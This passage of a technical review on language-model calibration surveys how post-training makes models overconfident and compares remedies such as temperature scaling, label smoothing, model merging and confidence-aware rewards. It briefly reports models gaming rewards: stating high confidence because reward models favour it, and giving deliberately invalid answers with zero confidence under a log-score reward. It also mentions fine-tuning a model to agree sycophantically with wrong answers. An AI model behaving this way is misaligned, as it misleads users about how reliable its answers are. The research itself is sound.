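which is the lowest value that any single confidence can reach here. The adjustment is simple. Whenever confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every answer in the top group by 0.643, then rescale everything to add up to 1. The top group goes from 0.7 to 0.45, the total is now 0.75, and 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. The wordings within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the loss on the full text falls by the same 0.023 nats per question. A model that is miscalibrated in this way has missed an easy improvement.

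The central theorem of the paper turns this example into an equivalence. Write C(x) for the model's confidence on question x, and let τ be any rule that assigns each level of confidence an adjustment between −1 and 1. The adjusted model p_τ multiplies the probability of each answer in the top group by e^τ(C(x)), leaves the other answers alone, and rescales. With L for the average log loss, the theorem is

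P(top group is right | C = c) = c for every c ⇔ L(p) ≤ L(p_τ) for every τ

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. In the example, τ(0.7) is ln 0.643, or about −0.44. The proof uses the slope of the loss, which at any level of confidence equals confidence minus accuracy, here 0.7 − 0.6, so it is zero only when the two match. Because the loss is convex in the adjustment, a zero slope also means that no adjustment would lower the loss. A more general version of the result covers models that are only approximately calibrated.

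The theorem doesn't show that real training finds these adjustments. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own spread of answers, the adjustments are easy for it to learn | Conjectured, with a proof that they are simple to compute |
| If the adjustments are easy to learn, training leaves none of them unused | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker statement in earlier work |
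| If none are left unused, the model is calibrated | Proved |

The first step is needed because a model writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability at the first token, before there is an answer to classify. In the Jungle Book example, an answer that opens with "Sterling" will almost certainly end up in the top group, one that opens with a different name will not, and one that opens with "It" (for "It was...") still has a 70% chance. To bring its confidence down to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of "Sterling" by 0.86, multiply the probability of the other names by 1.33, and leave "It" unchanged. It can do this only if it can predict how likely each opening is to lead to the top group. Given those predictions, a small, fixed computation produces the right token probabilities, but the model is not guaranteed to learn this computation in training.

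In practice, calibration therefore requires that the model can predict its own spread of answers from the question alone, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The test questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions are about common misconceptions.

The second step depends on how developers train their models. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue after the held-out loss has started to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues tested, are badly overconfident while base language models are not.

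### Tests on open questions

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict whether models trained on preferences or rewards, or models that reason before they answer, will be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others. They used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level). None of the questions were multiple-choice. Each prompt contained five solved examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, written-out reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question. For the factual questions, a separate language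 model judged which answers meant the same thing.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions. The two results can both be true because the studies measure different kinds of confidence.

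Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Most had been through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell which kind was responsible. The Mistral-7B comparison is more informative. Of the three versions compared, the one trained with SFT and DPO was the worst calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it. But the comparison covers only one line of models, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

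### What chain-of-thought reasoning does to confidence

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so the condition behind the theory fails. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

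The base models became underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning lead to the right number and the other 20 contain various mistakes. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it, measured by its share of the answers, is only 60%. If most problems go this way, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

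This underconfidence appears only when the model is scored on its most common answer. A user who sees one randomly chosen response to the problem above has a 60% chance of getting the right number, so 60% confidence is about right for that user.

The result also depends on where in the response confidence is measured. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports extreme overconfidence in models that reason before giving a decision, after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. One likely reason is that the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes its decision, so the model assigns that decision a probability close to 1. Sampling several chains of reasoning would reveal disagreement that the final token's probability in any one chain does not show.

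Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition about prediction more directly by training a probe for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. Each probe was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained it to give the original model's final answers, right or wrong, directly from the question, which meant skipping the reasoning for chain-of-thought prompts.

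The five models each answered GSM8K questions in three styles, giving 15 cases. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter could closely match the model's own spread of answers. Both the match and the calibration were poor when the models used chain-of-thought and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The probe needs no answer key, so it might be used to predict calibration on unlabelled questions. The evidence so far comes from one model family and one dataset, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers.

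### Why rewards favour certainty

A simple calculation shows why training on rewards can make a model overconfident. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, the first is right with probability 0.6, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose a model gives the first answer to a question with probability q, and that answer is correct 60% of the time. The expected reward for correct answers is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is always to give the first answer, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Under the log loss, the best value of q is 0.6.

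The same arithmetic applies to ambiguous questions. If 60% of the people who ask about the snake mean the 1967 film, a model with perfect knowledge of both films minimises its log loss by answering Holloway 60% of the time and Johansson 40%. A model rewarded for matching what each person meant does best by always answering Holloway. Its samples would then all agree, with no sign that the question had a second reading. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test ambiguous questions, so this is an inference from the objectives.

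In practice, training uses learned preferences more often than a simple reward for correct answers, and researchers have proposed two explanations of how these preferences lead to overconfidence.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attribute overconfidence to the reward model. They used responses from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a random high confidence score added, from 7 to 10 (e.g. "Confidence: 9"), and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was the worse of its pair. A model trained to maximize reward from such a reward model would learn to state high confidence regardless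 of the quality of its answer.

They also trained Llama3-8B in several ways with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The table shows the results for verbalised confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning.

| Training | Error rate | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.282 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 0.236 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
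| PPO, with requests for confidence | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.229 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 0.230 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT alone, but this model's ECE was lower (better) after PPO in 9 of their 12 comparisons (six tests, each with and without chain of thought). This seems to be mainly because the model made fewer mistakes. For Mistral-7B, the changes in ECE were small, with some increases and some decreases.

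The third row is better evidence for their account. In that run, some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. The resulting ECE nearly equals the error rate, a sign that the model stated almost full confidence in every answer, and the ROC-AUC is close to chance. On all six tests without chain of thought, the ECE was within 1.2 points of the error rate. So the bias did great damage when the reward model scored stated confidence directly.

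Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence line, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a response gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. Neither method requires the correct answers, since both use the reward or the human preference as a stand-in for correctness.

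Both corrections sharply reduced ECE, but on this test neither ranked answers better than the model with SFT alone. They changed the model's stated confidence more than they changed which answers it was confident in. A version for DPO did better on Mistral-7B, with a lower ECE than ordinary DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons and a higher ROC-AUC in all 12.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference collapse can make answer probabilities overconfident. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected this would favour the first by 60 to 40. Training on chosen and rejected responses tends to push the ratio much further, and preference collapse occurs when the model gives the rejected response almost no probability. In their account, the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions,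 where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

Their evidence is less direct than the reward-model experiment. They show that four tuned models are overconfident, but they do not vary the degree of preference collapse to see whether calibration changes with it. They also chose these models for their poor calibration, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. The sample therefore can't show how common poor calibration is among tuned models.

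Their remedy is a short round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the answer. They tested the models on other questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training.

| Model | ECE before, same datasets | ECE after | ECE before, ARC-Challenge | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
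| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Accuracy also rose in all eight cases. A second version of the method trained the models on the text of the questions too. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even though the loss included a term to limit calibration error. Xiao and colleagues argue that every type of model has a level of accuracy above which it can't be perfectly calibrated, and that the extra training pushed the models past it.

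Training on questions with known answers could correct a model's overconfidence regardless of its cause, so the success of that training doesn't confirm the proposed cause. The two explanations are also compatible, since one concerns the confidence expressed in a model's output and the other concerns the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

Training on rewards does not always harm calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose by only 0.006, well within chance, though the training was brief. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's calibration on forecasting questions was near-perfect after SFT and then reinforcement learning.

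Reinforcement learning is also compatible with calibration in principle. The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues extends from the log loss to any proper loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. One such loss is the Brier score, which can be used to build a reward.

### Is supervised fine-tuning harmful by itself?

SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts that it will preserve calibration on questions like those in the tuning data. The Mistral-7B comparison is consistent with this. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that SFT alone worsened the calibration of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on MMLU. The multilingual study by Huang and colleagues also found worse calibration after SFT alone, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially.

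Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions, while the other studies used multiple choice. Under the theory, this difference shouldn't matter by itself, because multiple choice is a special case in which each answer letter is its own group. It could matter indirectly if ordinary instruction data contains many direct questions and few that call for a single letter.

They also measure confidence differently. The first uses the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning, while the others use the probabilities of the listed options. The choice of score can affect the conclusion. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 confidence scores on six models and three datasets, for a total of 216 combinations. The scores got worse between the first and last rounds of SFT in 110 of these combinations, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

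The difference between the tuning data and the test explains more of the results. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the damage to calibration to this difference, since MMLU is unlike the instruction data they trained on. They add, citing earlier studies, that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, and they argue that this weakens a mathematical guarantee about calibration on unfamiliar data.

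When the tuning data does resemble the test, SFT tends to improve calibration, even on multiple choice, as in the remedy of Xiao and colleagues. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, SFT on the decision token lowered ECE to about 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.04 on a content-moderation task. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same Qwen3-4B model and the same training data, drawn from the seven tasks in the test. SFT gave an average ECE of 0.034 and the highest ROC-AUC, at 0.879, against 0.809 for reinforcement learning and 0.785 for DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT seems able to repair some of the damage that stage does to calibration.

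How closely a question resembles the training data may depend more on its form than on its subject. The gains in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* extended to data unlike the training set, and Xiao and colleagues' models improved on ARC-Challenge, which is also multiple choice. One could test this directly by fine-tuning a base model on ordinary instruction data, then asking it the same questions with and without answer options.

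The choice of model may also explain some of the disagreement. Mistral-7B, which Nakkiran and colleagues compared stage by stage, lost little calibration in the multilingual study too, while Gemma2-2B lost far more with the same training data. If Nakkiran and colleagues had used Gemma2-2B instead, SFT might have looked much more harmful.

The length of training also matters, because the theory assumes that training stops before the held-out loss rises. *Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned some models for ten passes through the data and tested them after each pass. It used PRR, which measures how well confidence ranks answers, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, so two teams could tune the same model on the same data and disagree about the effect of SFT only because they stopped at different points.

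## Can calibration be restored after instruction tuning?

Of the remedies already discussed, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model its own answer as if the user had written it, Leng and colleagues corrected the reward, and Xiao and colleagues added a short round of SFT on multiple-choice questions. Other remedies change the SFT loss, the model's weights, the reward in reinforcement learning, or just the confidence score. Some remedies improve how confidence scores rank answers, while others improve only the scale of the scores.

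### Rescaling the score afterwards

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence without changing the model itself. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before this conversion. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Kadavath and colleagues used a T of 2.5 to repair the calibration of their RLHF model. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that people mostly set a language model's temperature by hand, to vary its text. Calibration instead requires fitting T to answers already marked right or wrong.

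The method also works on a confidence that the model states in words. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats a stated confidence s as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", which gives

s_T = sigmoid((1/T) × ln(s / (1 − s))), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The best T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on the marked answers. For the 100 answers in the worked example on ECE, the best T is about 2.4.

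| Original confidence | Confidence at T = 2.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

ECE falls from 0.224 to 0.12. ROC-AUC stays at 0.79 and C@80 at 60%, because s_T rises whenever s rises and the answers keep their order. That holds for any positive T. The last row shows a limit of the method: no temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so these answers remain badly overconfident. (Platt scaling, which adds a constant inside the sigmoid, can do this.)

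Applying one temperature to several logits can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 to the four options of one question and 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 to those of another, so it is slightly more confident about the second. At T = 2, its top probability is still 0.50 on the first question but only about 0.38 on the second.

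With only two options, this can't happen. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the yes/no logits of models judging whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered ECE and the Brier score for the overconfident Gemma-31B, while ROC-AUC hardly changed and the answers stayed the same.

Temperature scaling takes almost no computation, but it needs answers marked correct or incorrect, and Hu and colleagues object that each task needs its own set. It also can't help with ambiguity, because a clear question and an ambiguous one that have the same score before rescaling still have the same score afterwards.

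### Label smoothing during SFT

The ordinary SFT loss on a token is −ln P(correct token), which keeps falling until the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

loss = −(1 − β) × ln P(correct token) − (β/K) × Σ ln P(v), summed over all tokens v

With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of just over 0.9. This cap can't fully explain better calibration on multiple-choice tests, where researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1. If one letter has a probability of 0.9 and the others have less than a millionth each, the model still looks certain after rescaling.

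Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the damage from SFT partly to less varied internal features, and they argue that smoothing counteracts this loss of variety. They show that smoothing is equivalent to a kind of estimation that other researchers have linked to more varied features. The argument is plausible but indirect, since it relies on several results from other settings.

The effect is clear. The table shows ECE after SFT on the Tulu3 instruction data, measured on MMLU in English and on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages.

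| Model | English, plain SFT | English, smoothed | 42 languages, base | 42 languages, plain SFT | 42 languages, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 8B (3.1 for the 42 languages) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |

Accuracy changed by half a point at most. In the multilingual study, Huang and colleagues smoothed only the instruction data, which came from widely used languages. Calibration also improved in languages missing from that data, such as Yoruba. The gains were smaller on their harder test, MMLU-ProX, where the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.148.

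Smoothing improved calibration much less in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove that there is a limit to how concentrated the predictions of a small model with a large vocabulary can be. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence. Gemma2-2B improved the most, even though it is also small and has an even larger vocabulary. They attribute this partly to a cap on the size of its logits.

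Label smoothing can also use a lot of memory. The usual memory-saving code for SFT avoids storing logits for the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens on Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation needed 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote faster code that needs 1,164 MB.

The larger drawback is that label smoothing has to be applied during SFT, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. Neither study covers training after SFT. Preference or reward training might well undo the benefit, since its objective favours certainty. Simple rescaling may also work better. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than label smoothing, though the evidence it cites predates current language models.

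### Merging the base and tuned models

Hu and colleagues mix the weights of the base model with those of its tuned version. In the simplest form, each weight θ becomes

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ(base) + λ × θ(tuned)

so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Their main results use a version that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Neither needs any training or even a graphics processor. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, on IFEval (which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit) and on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset.

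| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

The best merge for MMLU-Pro, at λ = 0.4, is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the tuned model's ECE. Hu and colleagues found similar merges in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, where larger models gained more accuracy. They suggest λ = 0.5 as a default.

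On the other two tests, the trade-off looks much worse. At λ = 0.4, the model follows instructions about half as often as the tuned model and solves far fewer of the mathematics problems. Keeping those abilities would require staying near λ = 0.9, where ECE is only a fifth lower than in the tuned model.

Even that small step reduces safety. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, the safety score fell from 86.4 for the tuned model to 58.2 at λ = 0.9 for Gemma, and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this, since the base model scores 60.3 and every merge scores lower.

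### Rewards based on a scoring rule

Reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

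R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever answer the model gives, the best confidence to state is q = p, which makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if a question has two plausible answers with chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of being right, giving the likelier answer with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Giving that answer with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and giving the other answer with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

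Some proper scoring rules can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the best expected reward for an answer is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has an expected reward of 0, so it would be the better choice on hard questions. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where a model had to guess the next draw from five options. The version trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but gave it no accuracy. On real questions it didn't do this, but it performed slightly worse than the Brier version.

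In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, but they had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. All figures are for stated confidence, except in the third row, where a second 7-billion-parameter model supplies the confidence.

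| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | ROC-AUC | Six other datasets, accuracy | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike temperature scaling, RLCR improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the scale of the confidences. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and on such data the model's average confidences in several incompatible answers often added up to more than 1.

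The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated before training, so RLCR created calibration here rather than restoring it. A second experiment is closer to restoration because it started from an instruction-tuned model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. On the six other datasets, the model's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and its accuracy rose slightly.

The extra reward term can lower accuracy. After training on mathematics problems, the RLCR model scored 50.9% on unrelated datasets, against 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. RLCR also makes responses longer, mostly because they include a written analysis of uncertainty. On HotpotQA they averaged 249 tokens with RLCR and 92 without it. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward itself.

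RLCR has since become a common starting point. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses it as a baseline for training models to meet a set level of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for coverage at chosen levels of risk, a quantity related to C@80. With this reward added, removing the Brier term made little difference or helped, which suggests that a scoring rule is not the only good way to train confidence.

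### Using the model's own confidence as the reward

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) presents RLSF, which, unlike RLCR, does not need questions with known answers. RLSF generates ten responses to each question, each starting with a different token. It scores each response by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over every position in the final answer. It prefers responses with larger gaps and uses these preferences to train the model, either through a reward model and PPO or directly through DPO.

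Rewarding confidence seems an odd way to treat overconfidence, and the results are mixed. ECE improved in four of six comparisons with PPO but in only one of six with DPO.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
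| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

The model in the first row, whose calibration improved the most, is right 97% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most 3 points. Nearly all of its ECE of 0.161 must therefore have been underconfidence, and making it more confident was the right correction. Phi-2's ECE fell by 5.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.7, so its calibration may have improved mainly because it made fewer mistakes.

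RLSF increases the compute needed to train the model, because of the ten responses per question, but not the compute needed to use it. Its main risk, as van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can reinforce errors the model is already confident about. On an ambiguous question, it would presumably strengthen whichever reading already has the most confident answer.

### When several answers count as correct

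The calibration results for label smoothing, merging, RLCR and RLSF come from questions with one accepted answer. Ambiguity appears mostly in the instructions given to the model. Damani and colleagues' longer prompt mentions ambiguities in the question as a possible source of uncertainty, and the prompt in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tells the model to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading".

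The derivation for RLCR still applies to ambiguous questions, but p is then the chance that the grader accepts the answer. In the Jungle Book example (a 0.6 chance that the asker means the 1967 film, and a 90% chance of the right name for that film against 50% for the 2016 one), the best confidence to state depends on the grading:

| Answer | Only the film the asker meant counts | Either film counts |
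|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Scarlett Johansson | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If a correct answer about either film counts, the model learns to answer "Holloway" with 90% confidence, which doesn't show that the question had a second reading. If only a correct answer about the intended film counts, the model learns to give 54% confidence, which is calibrated, but a user can't tell whether the doubt is about the film or the actor.

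Asking for several answers at once would reveal more. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of accepted answers minus the average Brier score, so the best confidence for each answer is again its chance of being accepted. When several answers can be right, these chances may add up to more than 1, as in the last column of the table.

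They tested the method on DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions that each have one or more accepted diagnoses. A model that listed three diagnoses was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 for its first diagnosis and 0.02 for whether the list contained any accepted one. It covered more of the accepted diagnoses than three samples from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer, and used fewer than half the tokens. However, its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

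The method did worse on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, where each question has one accepted answer. ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, but the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. The uncertainty comes from the missing paragraphs. The questions are clearly worded, although Puri and colleagues call them ambiguous.

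Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, train a model to reproduce the distribution of valid answers to a task. Their data covers more than 90 tasks with no single right output, such as predicting people's opinions or drawing numbers from a distribution. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. It sees only the description when predicting the first output, so it minimizes its expected loss there by matching the distribution of real answers. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, computed only on the outputs, and makes one pass through the data.

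On tasks from sources not used in training, models trained with Spectrum Tuning had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with the base models and the official tuned versions. The official tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning left accuracy unchanged in ten cases, improved it in three and lowered it in two.

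Sorensen and colleagues' method is more an alternative to ordinary instruction tuning than a repair, because they start from the base model and don't train it on chat. In principle the method suits ambiguous questions well, because a model trained on representative data would learn to answer each interpretation as often as people intend it. But their multiple-choice test tasks involve opinions, preferences and similar judgements, not ambiguous questions of fact. A model that splits its answers between two films the user might mean is also still answering without asking which one.

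## Does restating the question before answering improve confidence scores?

The answer "Sterling Holloway" doesn't show which *Jungle Book* film it refers to. Cole and colleagues proposed making this visible with disambiguate-then-answer, in which the model first rewrites the question to have one definite reading, then answers the rewritten version. They had found that PaLM could barely identify the questions that human raters had marked as ambiguous. They concluded that a model should begin every answer by establishing exactly which question it is answering.

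### The prompt and the samples

Each prompt for the ambiguous datasets began with six solved examples. Three were clear questions with their answers, and three were ambiguous questions, each followed by one rewritten version and the answer to that version. Given the Jungle Book question, a model that imitates the ambiguous examples might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*?" and then "Sterling Holloway". It can also imitate the clear examples and answer without rewriting the question.

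For ambiguous questions, as for clear ones, PaLM produced a greedy output and ten samples. Each sample could interpret the question differently, but sampling repetition compared only the final answers.

In theory, restating need not change this score. In the running example, a model that restates first picks the 1967 film with probability 0.6 and then names Holloway with probability 0.9, so he still appears in 54% of samples at temperature 1, just as when the model answers directly. Restating can help only if it changes those probabilities, for example if the model produces the right actor's name more reliably once the film's date is in the text.

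Likelihood is more sensitive to restating, because a sentence has many possible wordings. If the exact restatement above has a probability of 0.2, the likelihood of the whole output is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Counting only the tokens of the answer would give 0.9, which leaves out the uncertainty about the film. Neither figure is close to 0.54. Cole and colleagues say in a footnote that longer restatements confound the use of likelihood.

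### Results for PaLM

The table compares likelihood and repetition on five sets of questions. For the first two, the solved examples in the prompt contained no restatements.

| Questions | Accuracy | Score | ROC-AUC | ECE | C@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, clear ones only | 51.7% | Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| | | Repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| TriviaQA | 72.5% | Likelihood | 0.826 | 0.205 | 87.6% |
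| | | Repetition | 0.844 | 0.052 | 88.1% |
| AmbigQA | 44.8% | Likelihood | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| | | Repetition | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
| SituatedQA, time | 35.7% | Likelihood | 0.757 | 0.223 | 9.4% |
| | | Repetition | 0.797 | 0.119 | 13.5% |
| SituatedQA, place | 35.6% | Likelihood | 0.759 | 0.221 | 10.4% |
| | | Repetition | 0.800 | 0.120 | 13.7% |

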